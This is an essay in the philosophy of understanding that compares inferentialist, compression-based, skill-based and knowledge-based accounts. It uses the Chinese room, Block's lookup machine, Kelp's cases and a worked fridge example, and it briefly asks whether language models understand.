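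An inferentialist might question whether anyone in this example has the ability at all. Searle can infer which shape to hand out next, but he can't infer that the man went hungry, because he doesn't know the symbols are about a man. If anything can draw inferences about restaurants, it is the whole system of Searle, his rules and his paper, and some of his critics say that this system does understand the story.

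Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. He rejects the suggestion that a separate subsystem in him would understand it, saying that this subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He accuses his critics of begging the question, but his own reply is open to the same charge. If a second system in his head did understand Chinese, he might not know about it.

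The room is also an example about language. Searle can understand restaurants without knowing Chinese. To reach a conclusion about understanding a subject, we have to add that something which does not understand sentences about restaurants cannot use them to make inferences about restaurants. This is plausible, but it suggests that the room only seems to have the inferential ability. If so, it is not a counterexample to the view that the ability is sufficient for understanding. An inferentialist who gives this reply can no longer tell from correct answers alone whether someone has the ability, so she has to give up Ylikoski's criterion.

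### Ability as a sign of understanding

Søndergaard agrees with van Camp that understanding is an underlying state, which abilities demonstrate but do not constitute. If so, the copier and the lookup machine show some of the signs of understanding but lack the state. It is difficult to say what that state is, and why people should care about it if the answers are right anyway.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) begin *Why We Care About Understanding* by asking why people care. We depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, so we need to find people with robust competence, a stable ability to succeed at certain tasks in many different situations. This competence is hard to observe directly. Compiling someone's record takes a lot of work, most of the record comes from routine conditions, and two people with the same record may perform very differently when something new happens.

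Asking a mechanic a few questions, such as how the cooling system works or what would happen if the thermostat stuck, is quicker than measuring their competence directly. Queloz and Beckmann propose in their Proxy Hypothesis that the concept of understanding developed as an efficient substitute for measuring robust competence directly. It helps people decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Hannon thinks the concept serves to identify good explainers. Queloz and Beckmann reverse this and treat good explanations as one of the signs people use to find those who are competent.

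They distinguish understanding from competence, and they think Brandom equates the two when he tells students to aim for practical mastery. A person's competence is what she succeeds in doing, while her understanding is a matter of how her mind is organised. Competence can also come from things other than understanding. Achilles was formidable in battle mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes, whereas Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had grasped the shape of their orbits.

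On this view, people use the concept of understanding to track whether someone has a mental model. Queloz and Beckmann take the idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of an internal representation with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it represents. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid that circulates through the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Because these things are connected in her model as they are in the engine, she can work out which repair will help.

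They accordingly define a cognitive system as understanding a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and makes data about the domain easier to predict and compress. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to more data. Since nobody can see a model in someone else's head, people rely on signs such as concise explanations, correct predictions, and success with hard cases and what-if questions. A less obvious sign is that a person's mistakes form a pattern. Someone who ignores air resistance will make predictable errors about feathers, while the errors of someone who doesn't understand falling bodies at all will be erratic.

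One objection to the definition is that many people understand things they cannot put into words. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of position, and can consist of settled patterns in what a person notices and infers. This is reasonable, but it brings them close to the view they reject, because having such a model may not differ much from having the ability to draw the inferences. They need their claims about compression to exclude Block's machine.

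### A table and a rule

As with Wilkenfeld's alternating digits, people do not need to store what they can predict. Queloz and Beckmann put this as an inequality that adds up the same two lengths as his measure. Let *D* be some data, *M* a model, and *L* the length of a description in bits. *L(M)* is the length of the model, and *L(D|M)* is the length of what one must still record about the data once one has the model. The model compresses the data if and only if

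*L(M)* + *L(D|M)* < *L(D)*.

Suppose a class measures the pressure of a gas at 100 combinations of temperature and volume. If each reading could be any of 1,024 equally likely values, it takes 10 bits to record, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The 100 readings take 1,000 bits, so *L(D)* = 1,000.

A student who memorises the 100 readings is using a table as a model. The table takes 1,000 bits, and no further bits are needed to specify the readings. A second student uses the rule that pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume. Suppose this rule takes 100 bits to write down. It doesn't fit perfectly because of measurement errors, but it narrows each reading down to four equally likely values. Specifying the right one takes two bits, so the 100 readings take another 200 bits. A third student uses a more elaborate rule that allows for forces between the molecules. This rule takes 180 bits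 but narrows each reading down to two values, so the readings take only another 100 bits.

| Model | *L(M)* | *L(D\|M)* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Simple rule | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Elaborate rule | 180 | 100 | 280 |

Both rules compress the data, but the table doesn't, since 1,000 is not less than 1,000. The rules also give answers for unmeasured temperatures, where the table is blank.

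Which rule is better depends on how much simplicity matters. Queloz and Beckmann suppose that people try to minimise *L(D|M)* + λ*L(M)*, where λ is the weight they give to a short model. If λ is 1, the elaborate rule is better, with a total of 280 against 300 for the simple rule. If λ is 2, the simple rule is better, with 400 against 460. A physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying the particulars of one culture may set it lower. People want to predict future data but can only learn from past data, and a preference for simple models helps to keep them from mistaking accidents for patterns.

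People also have practical reasons to prefer short models. They have to remember a model and reason with it, show others that they know what they are talking about, and teach what they know. Queloz and Beckmann think the need to demonstrate and teach knowledge explains why people value understanding in the form of a few clear principles, such as Kepler's three laws.

Others deny Wilkenfeld's claim that understanding is compression. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Kepler's laws compressed these records. A stenographer could also have compressed them by rewriting them in shorthand, but she would not have understood the planets any better. Kepler used patterns in the planets' motion, whereas the stenographer would have used patterns in Brahe's notation, so only Kepler could predict where Venus would be next. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding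 Better*, adds that a useful compression must keep enough information to support an explanation.

The same distinction applies to Block's machine, although Queloz and Beckmann do not discuss it. Block first describes the machine as a memorised table. He also describes a version in which conversations with the same opening share a branch of a tree, so that the machine stores the opening only once. This saves an enormous amount of space, but Block says it makes the machine no more intelligent. The distinction can explain why, since the tree uses a pattern in the list of conversations, not a pattern in gases or whatever else the conversations are about.

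Queloz and Beckmann's account of why people care about understanding gives less support to the verdict that Block's machine lacks it. People would be right to trust the machine, and a student could learn a lot of physics from its answers. If the point of the concept is to find competent advisers and teachers, applying it to the machine would do no harm. Queloz and Beckmann can say that the signs of understanding are reliable because it is hard, at least for human beings, to show them all without having a model. This justifies relying on the signs in people, but it leaves open whether they indicate understanding in something very unlike a person. It does not settle the case of Searle's room either. The rules in the room may well contain a compact model of what happens in restaurants, but Searle would deny that symbols can represent restaurants to anything that handles them only by shape.

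### Skill and responsibility

In a 2025 paper, *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, Stuart added a requirement about how a person acquired her ability. He discusses the understanding that people show in what they can do, such as playing the piano or building climate models. Several philosophers, including Adrian Currie and Johannes Lenhard, identify this understanding with abilities. Stuart objects that some abilities are not achievements. A person with perfect eyesight can see more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but she doesn't understand more. By contrast, a radiologist who can spot tumours in X-rays understands something that other people don't.

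Stuart's explanation is that the radiologist has a skill. People learn skills for particular tasks by practice, and have some conscious control over how they use them. On his definition, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and is responsible, in a way that deserves praise, for having gained those skills. Stuart disagrees with Bengson that she also needs an intellectual grasp of her method. He cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed their skills before anybody had made the method explicit.

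This definition excludes the copier, the guesser and Cindy, because none of them has learned to do anything that would explain their success. It also excludes the lookup machine, which did not practise. In Searle's room, Searle becomes good at handling the symbols through practice, so he seems to have earned some understanding of how to manipulate them, but he has not earned any understanding of restaurants from them.

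The appeal to responsibility is the weak point. Suppose surgeons gave someone all of a mechanic's knowledge of engines, and she woke up able to diagnose and explain any fault. She would deserve no praise for this, but it would be odd to say that she did not understand engines. Stuart discusses the milder problem that people understand some things, such as a stop sign, with hardly any effort. He allows that there may be a deviant kind of understanding that deserves no praise, and says that skill is still what counts. If he is right, deserving praise seems to affect whether someone's understanding is an achievement, not whether they have it.

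Stuart worries that without responsibility we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with achievements, because their abilities far exceed ours. Queloz and Beckmann can exclude the telescope without appealing to praise, because it contains no model of the stars. The calculator is harder for them to exclude, because it works by compact rules that match the structure of arithmetic.

### What follows for language models

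These accounts lead to different conclusions about large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word. Stuart concludes that neither current nor near-future AI can have pragmatic understanding. He says that to be responsible for something, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them, and that most philosophers of AI deny that present systems meet these conditions. He grants that the question is controversial and does not try to settle it. He thinks people can still increase their own understanding by learning to use AI skilfully.

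Stuart does not base this conclusion on wrong answers. In 2024 Kristian Barman, de Regt and two colleagues proposed a test of scientific understanding for both people and machines. To pass, an agent must have a sufficiently complete representation of a phenomenon, give consistent and empirically adequate explanations of it, and draw a broad range of correct what-if inferences. Stuart accepts that advanced language models have the ability to produce explanations, and that most AI may meet the what-if condition, depending on how we measure breadth. He rejects the test because it measures abilities and not skills. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer argued in 2023 that AI systems' unpredictable errors were a sign that they lacked understanding. Such an argument weakens as errors become rarer, and it would not apply to Block's machine, which would make none.

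Block's calculation shows that language models are not lookup machines. No computer can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a model that answers sensibly for an hour must be using patterns of some kind. Queloz and Beckmann think the important question is which patterns it uses. A model might rely on which words tend to occur together, on the grammar of English, or on the structure of the things the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to develop today's models, argues that good prediction requires the last of these. To predict how a detective story ends, for example, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in it.

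Queloz and Beckmann do not think that successful prediction is enough to show that a system understands. But they expect a system trained mainly to predict well to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which has great predictive power but is too complex for anyone to communicate. Human beings are under pressure to keep their models simple because they have to show and teach what they understand, and such a system is under no similar pressure.

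In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) suggest that language models fit Brandom's semantic inferentialism. A model that learns only from text has no senses, so it connects the word "pig" with other words rather than with pigs it has seen. People correct how it uses words by rating its answers, much as speakers in Brandom's theory hold one another to norms. Arai and Tsugawa concede several tensions, including that Brandom's theory is about whole propositions while language models work with continuous numerical vectors, and that it is unclear whether the models use concepts in reasoning as Brandom requires.

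Even a perfect fit would support a view about meaning, not the view that understanding is inferential ability. An example from Arai and Tsugawa shows the difference. If someone replaced every sentence in a model's training data that says apples are red with one that says they are rainbow-coloured, the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured. It might use the word "apple" consistently and draw many inferences with it, but many of its conclusions about the colour of apples would be false, and to that extent it would not understand apples.

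## Whether truth or knowledge must be added

Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding requires only a mental representation that the person could adjust to draw effective inferences. Kelp objects with the case of a woman who makes up a very detailed history of the Indian elephant, in which its ancestors were pygmy elephants that lived on the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and work out what follows if she changes it, so she seems to meet the definition, but her story does not help her understand how elephants evolved.

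If her story is false, she can be excluded because her inferences are not effective. People who searched the seabed for fossils on her advice would find none. But Kelp also asks us to suppose that the story happens to be true in every detail. Her inferences would then be correct and the fossil hunters would succeed, yet she still seems to have understood nothing by making it up. Requiring an accurate representation would not exclude her either, because hers would be accurate.

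Kelp supports this judgement by imagining that the storyteller is a biology professor who wants to include her theory in a lecture. If the theory had improved her own understanding, it should improve her students' understanding too, which is what lectures are for. But we would find it unacceptable for her to teach it, even as an alternative to the standard theory. This argument is not very strong, because a professor should not teach a theory she has no evidence for, whether or not it is true. We can therefore object to the lecture without deciding whether it would improve the students' understanding.

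A defender of inferentialism can reply that the storyteller lacks the ability to draw inferences about elephants. She would answer other questions about their history correctly, but only by coincidence, because she would have told the same story if elephants had evolved somewhere else. Perhaps an ability to draw inferences about elephants has to depend somehow on what elephants are like. This reply still treats understanding as an ability, but it adds a condition on where a person's representation comes from, which is much of what Kelp wants.

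The storyteller may not believe her own story, and this could affect our judgement. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, gives an example in which both people believe their accounts. A biologist studies a phenomenon carefully and comes to know several things about it. The founder of a sect invents a theory of the same phenomenon, and data to support it, out of superstition, wishful thinking and a sense of what would further his interests as leader. He believes all of it, and by coincidence his beliefs exactly match the biologist's. Kelp thinks that the biologist understands the phenomenon better.

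This is a problem for Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that understanding requires mostly true beliefs and a grasp of how they fit together, but not knowledge. The biologist's beliefs are no more informative or coherent than the sect leader's, so Kvanvig would have to say that both understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp argues that understanding gives people access to the thing they understand, and that a made-up theory gives no access because it has no connection with the thing. Kvanvig could deny that understanding requires this kind of access.

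I share the intuition that the biologist is better off, but it may partly reflect whom we would trust. The sect leader would have believed anything he made up, so he would be an unreliable adviser on other questions. If he can answer every question about this phenomenon that the biologist can, it is less clear that she understands it better.

### Complete and connected knowledge

Kelp begins his own account with ideal understanding. He thinks that philosophers who look for the least that understanding requires tend to set the bar too high, as de Regt and Dieks did when they required a theory. He finds it more plausible that someone who knows everything about a thing understands it as well as possible. For the Earth, this would include knowing its size, shape and composition, and its relations to other things, such as its movement around the sun.

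The ideal includes more than explanations. Suppose a student learns that the acceleration of a falling body depends on the forces acting on it. She then hears Aristotle's explanation, that it depends on the body's mass, and cannot tell which to accept. When she learns Galileo's argument about two weights tied together, she can reject Aristotle's explanation. Kelp thinks she now understands falling bodies better than she did at the start, although she knew the correct explanation all along.

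Even complete knowledge is not quite enough for maximal understanding. Kelp describes a man who knows four things about a piece of blue litmus paper.

- Applying a certain substance caused the paper to turn red.
- Acids, and only acids, cause blue litmus paper to turn red.
- The substance is an acid.
- Applying the substance caused the paper to turn red because the substance is an acid.

This would normally be a decent understanding of what happened. But suppose the man heard each fact from a different person in a different language, and has not yet translated them all into one language. He knows all four facts but has not connected them, so he seems to understand little or nothing. Learning more facts this way would not help, even facts about how the first four are connected. The different languages only make the example more vivid.

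Kelp therefore requires knowledge to be well-connected: a person must base her beliefs on one another in a way that reflects how the facts support and explain one another. The man should base his belief that the substance is an acid on his beliefs that it turned the paper red and that only acids do that. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, give a similar example from physics. A student might know two explanations of a cannonball's fall, one from Newton's law of gravitation and one from the conservation of energy, without realising that they are related. Hubert and Malfatti add that a person's knowledge should also fit her wider beliefs about the world, such as those about other scientific theories.

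On Kelp's account, a person understands a thing maximally if her knowledge of it is complete and maximally well-connected. The closer she comes to this ideal, the better she understands the thing. Kelp doesn't say how to measure closeness in general, but he gives a rule for simple cases. Let *B* be the set of a person's beliefs about the thing, *K* the set of things she knows that affect how well she understands it, and *G* the set of connections between the things she knows. Ann understands the thing better than Ben if

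*B*(Ben) ⊆ *B*(Ann), *K*(Ben) ⊂ *K*(Ann) and *G*(Ben) ⊆ *G*(Ann).

The sign ⊆ means that everything in Ben's set is also in Ann's, and ⊂ means that Ann's set also contains something that Ben's doesn't. Suppose Ann is the biologist and Ben the sect leader. They have the same beliefs, but she knows things that he merely believes, and she has made every connection between known facts that he has. She therefore understands the phenomenon better. The rule does not rank two people who each know something the other doesn't, for example when one has a broader understanding and the other a deeper one.

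The litmus case supports inferentialism at least as much as it supports Kelp's view. Someone who believes that a substance is an acid because of two other beliefs has normally inferred it from them. Neither the man who heard his facts in four languages nor the man with the computer textbook drew such an inference.

### An all-knowing agent who cannot infer

Kelp nevertheless denies that understanding requires the ability to draw inferences. He imagines an agent who knows everything, including which statements follow from which others. This agent can't draw inferences or make predictions, and has no need to, since he already knows what the results would be. Kelp still finds it plausible that the agent understands everything.

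Søndergaard says that one can reject this intuition, but that accepting it would do little harm. Perhaps ideal agents can understand things without inferential ability, but human minds can store only so much information. The ability to work out new things lets people deal with many more situations. He compares this to the saying about giving a man a fish and teaching him to fish. The man might prefer to receive a fish every day, but if nobody will bring him one, he is better off knowing how to catch them.

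This explains why inferential ability matters so much to people, but it does not show that understanding consists in it. Kelp's agent, like Block's lookup machine, only has to be logically possible. If he is possible and does understand things, then inferential ability is not part of what understanding is, even if humans cannot understand much without it.

However, it is not clear that Kelp's description of the agent is coherent. The agent's knowledge has to be well-connected, or he would be no better off than the man who heard his facts in four languages. Kelp assumes that it is, and he doubts that an omniscient being's knowledge could be unconnected. But to say that one belief rests on another ordinarily means that the person inferred the first from the second, or would give up the first if she lost the second. An agent who cannot draw inferences has not inferred any of his beliefs, and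 it is hard to see how he could give one up because he had lost another. Kelp may be able to explain how beliefs can rest on one another without any inferential ability, but until he does, the example is weak evidence against inferentialism.

### Whether right answers guarantee a true model

Truth is a weaker requirement than knowledge, and some inferentialists think their account already includes it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call their notion of understanding factive, meaning that it requires truth, because people must get their what-if inferences right to understand something. They explain the accuracy of models in the same way. A model represents something to the extent that people can use it to make correct inferences about it. If those inferences include answers to what-if questions, the model also captures what the thing depends on.

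They allow for false assumptions, which modellers make to isolate one cause from others or just to keep the mathematics manageable. When an assumption is made only for mathematical convenience, modellers can replace it with a different, equally false one to check whether the result depends on it.

Verreault-Julien (2021), in *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation*, argues that correct answers to what-if questions don't guarantee an accurate model or a true explanation. For one thing, some correct answers explain nothing. The time *T* that a simple pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length *ℓ* and on the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

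*T* = 2π√(*ℓ*/*g*).

We can rearrange this to get the length from the time:

*ℓ* = *gT*²/4π².

On Earth, a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. We can infer that a pendulum four metres long would take about four seconds, and that one taking four seconds would be about four metres long. Both inferences are correct, but only the length explains the time, much as a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. James Woodward's test for the difference is to ask what happens if we intervene. Lengthening the pendulum makes it swing more slowly, but slowing it down by taking it to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, doesn't make it longer.

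Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can accept this test and say that only answers that pass it count as explanatory. Verreault-Julien's other main example is harder for them. In Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, the electron moves around the nucleus in one of several fixed orbits and emits light when it drops to a lower one. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich points out that this model correctly answers a number of what-if questions about the light hydrogen emits. But according to modern quantum mechanics, these orbits don't exist. We can use the model to infer how the light would change if the orbits were different, and Verreault-Julien asks in what sense such an explanation could be true.

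One answer is that the model is right about how some things vary with others but wrong about what underlies this. Bokulich and Collin Rice think that people can have true information about what would happen if conditions were different, and so understand a phenomenon, without an accurate representation of it. Verreault-Julien does not think that his criticism refutes Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, and he suggests that they could retreat to this weaker view. He also recommends using something like a map key to state which features of a model are supposed to be features of the world, which for Bohr's model would not include the orbits.

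His criticism weakens their claim about models more than it weakens their claim about understanding. Someone who answers what-if questions correctly has some true beliefs, namely the answers. That is enough to make understanding factive in one sense, but it doesn't show that she got the answers from a true model.

### Useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that false assumptions can be valuable parts of science, not just unfortunate necessities. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules have no size and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but physicists use the law to understand real gases, and they don't expect future theories to do without idealisations. Elgin also thinks people can make progress by moving from one false belief to a better one. A future biologist might first believe that humans evolved from apes, and later that humans and apes had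 a common ancestor.

De Regt gives similar examples. Many economic models assume people are rational and always do what is best for themselves. This is obviously false, but it would be strange to say the models give economists no understanding of markets. Newton seems to have understood the tides, although his theory of gravity turned out to be false.

Kelp replies that we can learn from a theory without believing that it is literally true. A physicist can know the ideal gas law, how closely real gases approximate it and where it breaks down, and all of this brings her closer to complete knowledge of gases. Hubert and Malfatti likewise distinguish between a false theory and the true beliefs that people get from it. They think people can get true beliefs even from the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought left things when they burned. Burning adds oxygen to a substance,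 but the substance also loses some of its electrons to the oxygen, so the theory was right that something is lost.

This reply is convincing for the ideal gas law, because physicists know which parts of it are false, but much less convincing for phlogiston theory. Only someone who has learned modern chemistry can pick out the true part of that theory, and she doesn't need it to understand combustion. The chemists who believed in phlogiston could not have separated the true part from the rest. They made some correct predictions, so they had some true beliefs, but if they understood combustion at all, they did so partly through false ones. Hubert and Malfatti acknowledge that it is hard to extract truths from a false theory without hindsight.

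### Is accuracy valuable in itself?

Even if people can understand things through false representations, accuracy might still make their understanding better. Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, proposes that we evaluate understanding along at least two separate dimensions. One is how accurately a person represents the thing, and another is what her understanding enables her to do or infer. We can choose what to eat even though we judge food by both its taste and its nutritional value. Similarly, we can judge someone's understanding overall, with the context determining how much accuracy and ability matter. Ability matters more for building a bridge, while accuracy matters more for writing a theoretical physics textbook. Wilkenfeld says that his earlier definition did not give accuracy enough weight.

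Wilkenfeld argues for this with an example from the history of astronomy. When Copernicus first proposed that the planets go around the sun, his predictions were less accurate than those of astronomers who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth at the centre. Astronomers at the time could do little with either theory except make predictions. If ability were all that mattered, Ptolemy's followers would have understood better than Copernicus why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which Wilkenfeld finds implausible.

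He also imagines people with an elaborate theory for telling the future from the livers of dead animals. By pure chance, they always predict correctly where Venus will appear, but they don't seem to understand its movements very well. This example is less useful for showing that accuracy matters in itself, because people who succeed by pure chance arguably don't have a reliable ability either.

Søndergaard argues that accuracy improves understanding only by making a representation more usable. If a driver thinks his car is out of fuel when the battery is flat, he will fill the tank and the car still won't start. Accurate beliefs usually make people more reliable at a wider range of tasks. Søndergaard concludes that we don't need to count accuracy as a separate dimension, since usability already explains why we care about it. An account with one basic value is also simpler than one with two.

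Some truths are useless, such as the fact that a four-year-old's age to the seventh power is 16,384. Søndergaard replies that this fact doesn't help you understand the child either. He claims only that whenever greater accuracy improves someone's understanding, it also makes that person more reliable at a wider range of tasks. A counterexample would be someone who understands a thing better because their representation of it is more accurate, but who is no better at doing anything with it.

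Copernicus may be such a case. Søndergaard is inclined to say that the new theory was a temporary setback for understanding, since it raised many questions that Copernicus could not answer. For readers who disagree, he suggests that accuracy might only need to make a theory more useful later. But then how well Copernicus understood the planets would depend partly on what other people could do with his theory after he died, which is odd. Søndergaard also suggests that accuracy might only need to be useful in general. This could explain why people habitually value accuracy, but not why Copernicus understood the planets better.

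Stephen Grimm's refrigerator example is a simpler test. You open your refrigerator and find the light off and the inside warm. You notice that the cord is unplugged, and you think you understand why the refrigerator stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke it, and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire. You don't understand why it stopped, and the natural explanation is that you are wrong about the cause. Søndergaard's explanation is that you couldn't fix the refrigerator, because plugging it back in wouldn't work.

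Now suppose your mistake makes no practical difference, because your landlord replaces any refrigerator that stops working, whatever the cause. You only have to call him and find somewhere cool for the milk. You can do both just as well with the false explanation as with the true one, but with the false one you still don't understand why the refrigerator stopped.

Søndergaard could answer that he counts all of a person's interests, not just the immediate ones, and that you would be in trouble if you ever had to repair the refrigerator yourself. He also counts intellectual interests, so it matters whether you can say what would have happened if nobody had touched the cord. This gives the right verdict. But if answering such questions correctly is itself one of the tasks, being right about the cause is part of what makes an explanation usable. Søndergaard would then have included accuracy about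 causes in usability without showing that it matters only as a means to other things. He still seems right that truths nobody has any interest in don't improve understanding.

### The state and the threshold

Some of these disagreements are about understanding itself, and others are about how much of it a person needs before we can say outright that she understands something. Kelp points out that comparisons are often easier to judge than outright attributions. We can tell whether one person is taller than another from their heights alone, but to tell whether both are tall, we also need to know what counts as tall in the conversation.

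The dispute over the biologist and the sect leader concerns the state of understanding itself, because the question is which of them understands the phenomenon better. The same goes for Copernicus and Ptolemy's followers, although Wilkenfeld would add that who understands better depends on how much accuracy matters in the context. The elephant and litmus cases are also about the state. Lowering the threshold for understanding would not help the storyteller if her story adds nothing to her understanding. Kelp's case of the all-knowing agent is about what ideal understanding is, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In the refrigerator case, both sides agree that you don't understand why the refrigerator stopped, but they disagree about what is missing.

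The dispute about phlogiston is largely about the threshold for understanding. De Regt and his critics can agree that chemists who believed in phlogiston understood combustion better than people who knew nothing about it, and less well than chemists do now. They can still disagree about whether the earlier chemists' grasp of combustion was good enough to count as understanding.

In one of Kvanvig's examples, a woman has read about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains of North America and can answer any question about it correctly. But most books on the subject are wrong, and she had no reason to prefer the ones she happened to read. Kvanvig thinks that she understands the subject but doesn't know the things she believes about it, because she is right only by luck. If he is right, understanding does not require knowledge.

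Kelp doubts that the woman lacks knowledge. Suppose a father chooses a school for his daughter because it has the nicest building, and it happens to be the only school in the area that teaches evolution. Surely the daughter can come to know about the origin of species there, even though she could easily have gone to a school that taught her falsehoods. Kelp also argues that even if many of the woman's beliefs about the Comanches fall short of knowledge, she may still know what the correct theory says and that it is very plausible. For people who just want someone to answer their questions, that may be enough to make it true to say that she understands the subject.

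## How the purpose of a conversation selects the inferences that count

People want different things from someone who understands a thing, depending on the conversation. In an example from Nyrup and Robinson, a man called Mo says he understands how his fridge works. In an everyday conversation, he may mean only that he knows how to keep food fresh in it. Then the fridge breaks, and Mo says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. He has not forgotten anything, but he now wants someone to repair the fridge, and he thinks Jill can.

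Nyrup and Robinson explain the difference by the purpose that each conversation makes salient, often without anyone stating it. The relevant inferences are the ones needed to achieve that purpose. It is true to say that a person understands the thing if she can competently draw them, whatever others she can or cannot draw. When Mo talks about keeping food fresh, the relevant inferences include the one from an open door to sour milk. When he talks about the breakdown, they include the one from a running motor and warm shelves to a coolant leak. Mo can draw the first but not the second, so he counts as understanding the fridge only in the first conversation.

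The same sentence about Mo can be true in one conversation and false in another. If friends are borrowing Mo's flat and wonder where to put the fish, someone can truly tell them, "Ask Mo, he understands this fridge." The same words would be false if said to a person looking for a repairer. So the contrast between Mo's two remarks need not arise because the first is about how the fridge works and the second is about the fridge.

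Mo can get his fridge repaired by inferring that he should phone Jill, but that inference is easy to set aside because it is about Jill and not the fridge. A harder case is a man who replaces one part after another until the fridge works again, and never finds out which part had failed. He has repaired it without inferring the fault from the symptom, so that inference was not strictly necessary. The inferences a purpose requires must therefore depend on the means people have in mind and on how much time and money they are willing to spend. People who want a fridge repaired usually want someone who can find the fault without buying a whole set of new parts.

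A person can therefore draw many inferences about a thing and still not count as understanding it, because those inferences are the wrong ones. A physicist might be able to work out how much heat the fridge gives off and how much more electricity it would use in a warmer kitchen, but have no idea why it has stopped. Wilkenfeld gives the more extreme example of someone who can recite the fonts in a logic book, which nobody cares about when judging a student of logic. But information that is useless for one purpose may be essential for another. Remembering patterns of colour would be a terrible way for most people to understand a painting, but Wilkenfeld thinks it might be a good way for an artist who wants to know why the painting provokes such strong reactions.

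We judged the man with the computer textbook when his computer had just stopped working, which made repair the salient purpose. If his friends were instead choosing a computer to hold thousands of photographs, he might infer from what he had read that they need a large hard disk. In that conversation, it could be true to say that he understands computers.

### Ten inferences about a fridge

The following example, which is not Nyrup and Robinson's, shows how the verdicts depend on the purpose. Suppose only ten inferences about Mo's fridge matter to anyone, and five of them help keep food fresh.

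1. If the door stays open, the food will get warm.
2. If the milk stands in the door, it will go off sooner than at the back.
3. If hot soup goes in, the food next to it will warm up.
4. If the dial is at its coldest setting, the lettuce may freeze.
5. If the power fails but the door stays shut, the food will keep for a few hours.

The other five help to repair it.

6. If the light works but the motor is silent, the socket is not the problem.
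7. If the motor runs but nothing gets cold, the coolant may have leaked.
8. If the freezer is cold but the shelves are warm, ice may be blocking the air duct.
9. If dust covers the coils at the back, the motor will run for longer.
10. If the rubber seal has worn out, frost will build up inside.

Mo can draw inferences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Jill, who lives on takeaways, can draw 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their neighbour Rosa can draw 1, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

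| | Keeping food fresh | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Jill | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rosa | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose that understanding the fridge requires being able to draw at least four of the five relevant inferences. Mo then understands it in a conversation about keeping food fresh but not in one about repairing it, and the reverse is true of Jill. Rosa can draw more inferences than either of them, but she doesn't count as understanding the fridge in either conversation. With a threshold of three, she counts in both, and the results for Mo and Jill stay the same.

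Counting inferences this way treats them as equally important, which they rarely are. If the fridge's motor is running but nothing gets cold, someone who can draw only inference 7 will be more useful than Rosa, who can draw three of the others. A purpose can be as narrow as repairing this fridge today, and the narrower it is, the fewer inferences count.

The example also rules out one simple view of what context does. Suppose that each person had a single score, *u*, for how well she understands the fridge, and that a change of conversation did nothing except move the pass mark, *t*. In the conversation about food, Mo passes and Jill fails, so

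*u*(Mo) ≥ *t*₁ > *u*(Jill).

In the conversation about repair, Jill passes and Mo fails, so

*u*(Jill) ≥ *t*₂ > *u*(Mo).

The first line implies that Mo's score is higher than Jill's, and the second implies that it is lower. These can't both be true. Moving the pass mark on a single scale can change how many people pass, but not which of two people scores higher. So the purpose must affect what we measure as well as how much of it we require.

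Nyrup and Robinson argue that whether an explanation is good can depend on context and still be objective. Their comparison is with words for size, which also depend on context. A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner but short for a basketball player, and 260 picometres is big for an atom but small for most other things. Once we know which standard applies, we can measure whether someone is tall. Similarly, once we know that Mo wants his fridge repaired, there is a fact about whether Jill can work out what is wrong with it. But the comparison doesn't show how a change of purpose can reverse which of two explanations is better, because anyone who is tall for a basketball player is also tall for a miner. The word "good" is a closer match, since a good knife for bread is a bad one for peeling apples, and vice versa.

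### When only the standard goes up

Many of the philosophers' own examples don't involve a reversal. Søndergaard quotes one from *Understanding as representation manipulability*, where Wilkenfeld set out his definition. A young woman has scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement calculus test, which American pupils take at school. If she is applying for a summer job suited to a high-school student, her score may clearly show that she understands calculus. If she is applying to be a professor in an elite mathematics department, she clearly doesn't understand it. If she is applying to that department as a student, it isn't clear either way whether she understands it.

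A professor of mathematics can presumably draw all the inferences about calculus that a summer intern needs, and many more, so one scale with a movable pass mark would be enough for this example. The third verdict suggests that the pass mark is often vague. If it is unclear how much calculus a student needs to do well in the department, it will be equally unclear whether the applicant understands calculus.

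Context enters Wilkenfeld's definition partly through the standards for an effective inference. "Effective" could mean effective enough, as in the calculus case, or effective for one purpose but not another, as in the fridge case. The definition permits both readings, which is an advantage, but it does not distinguish them.

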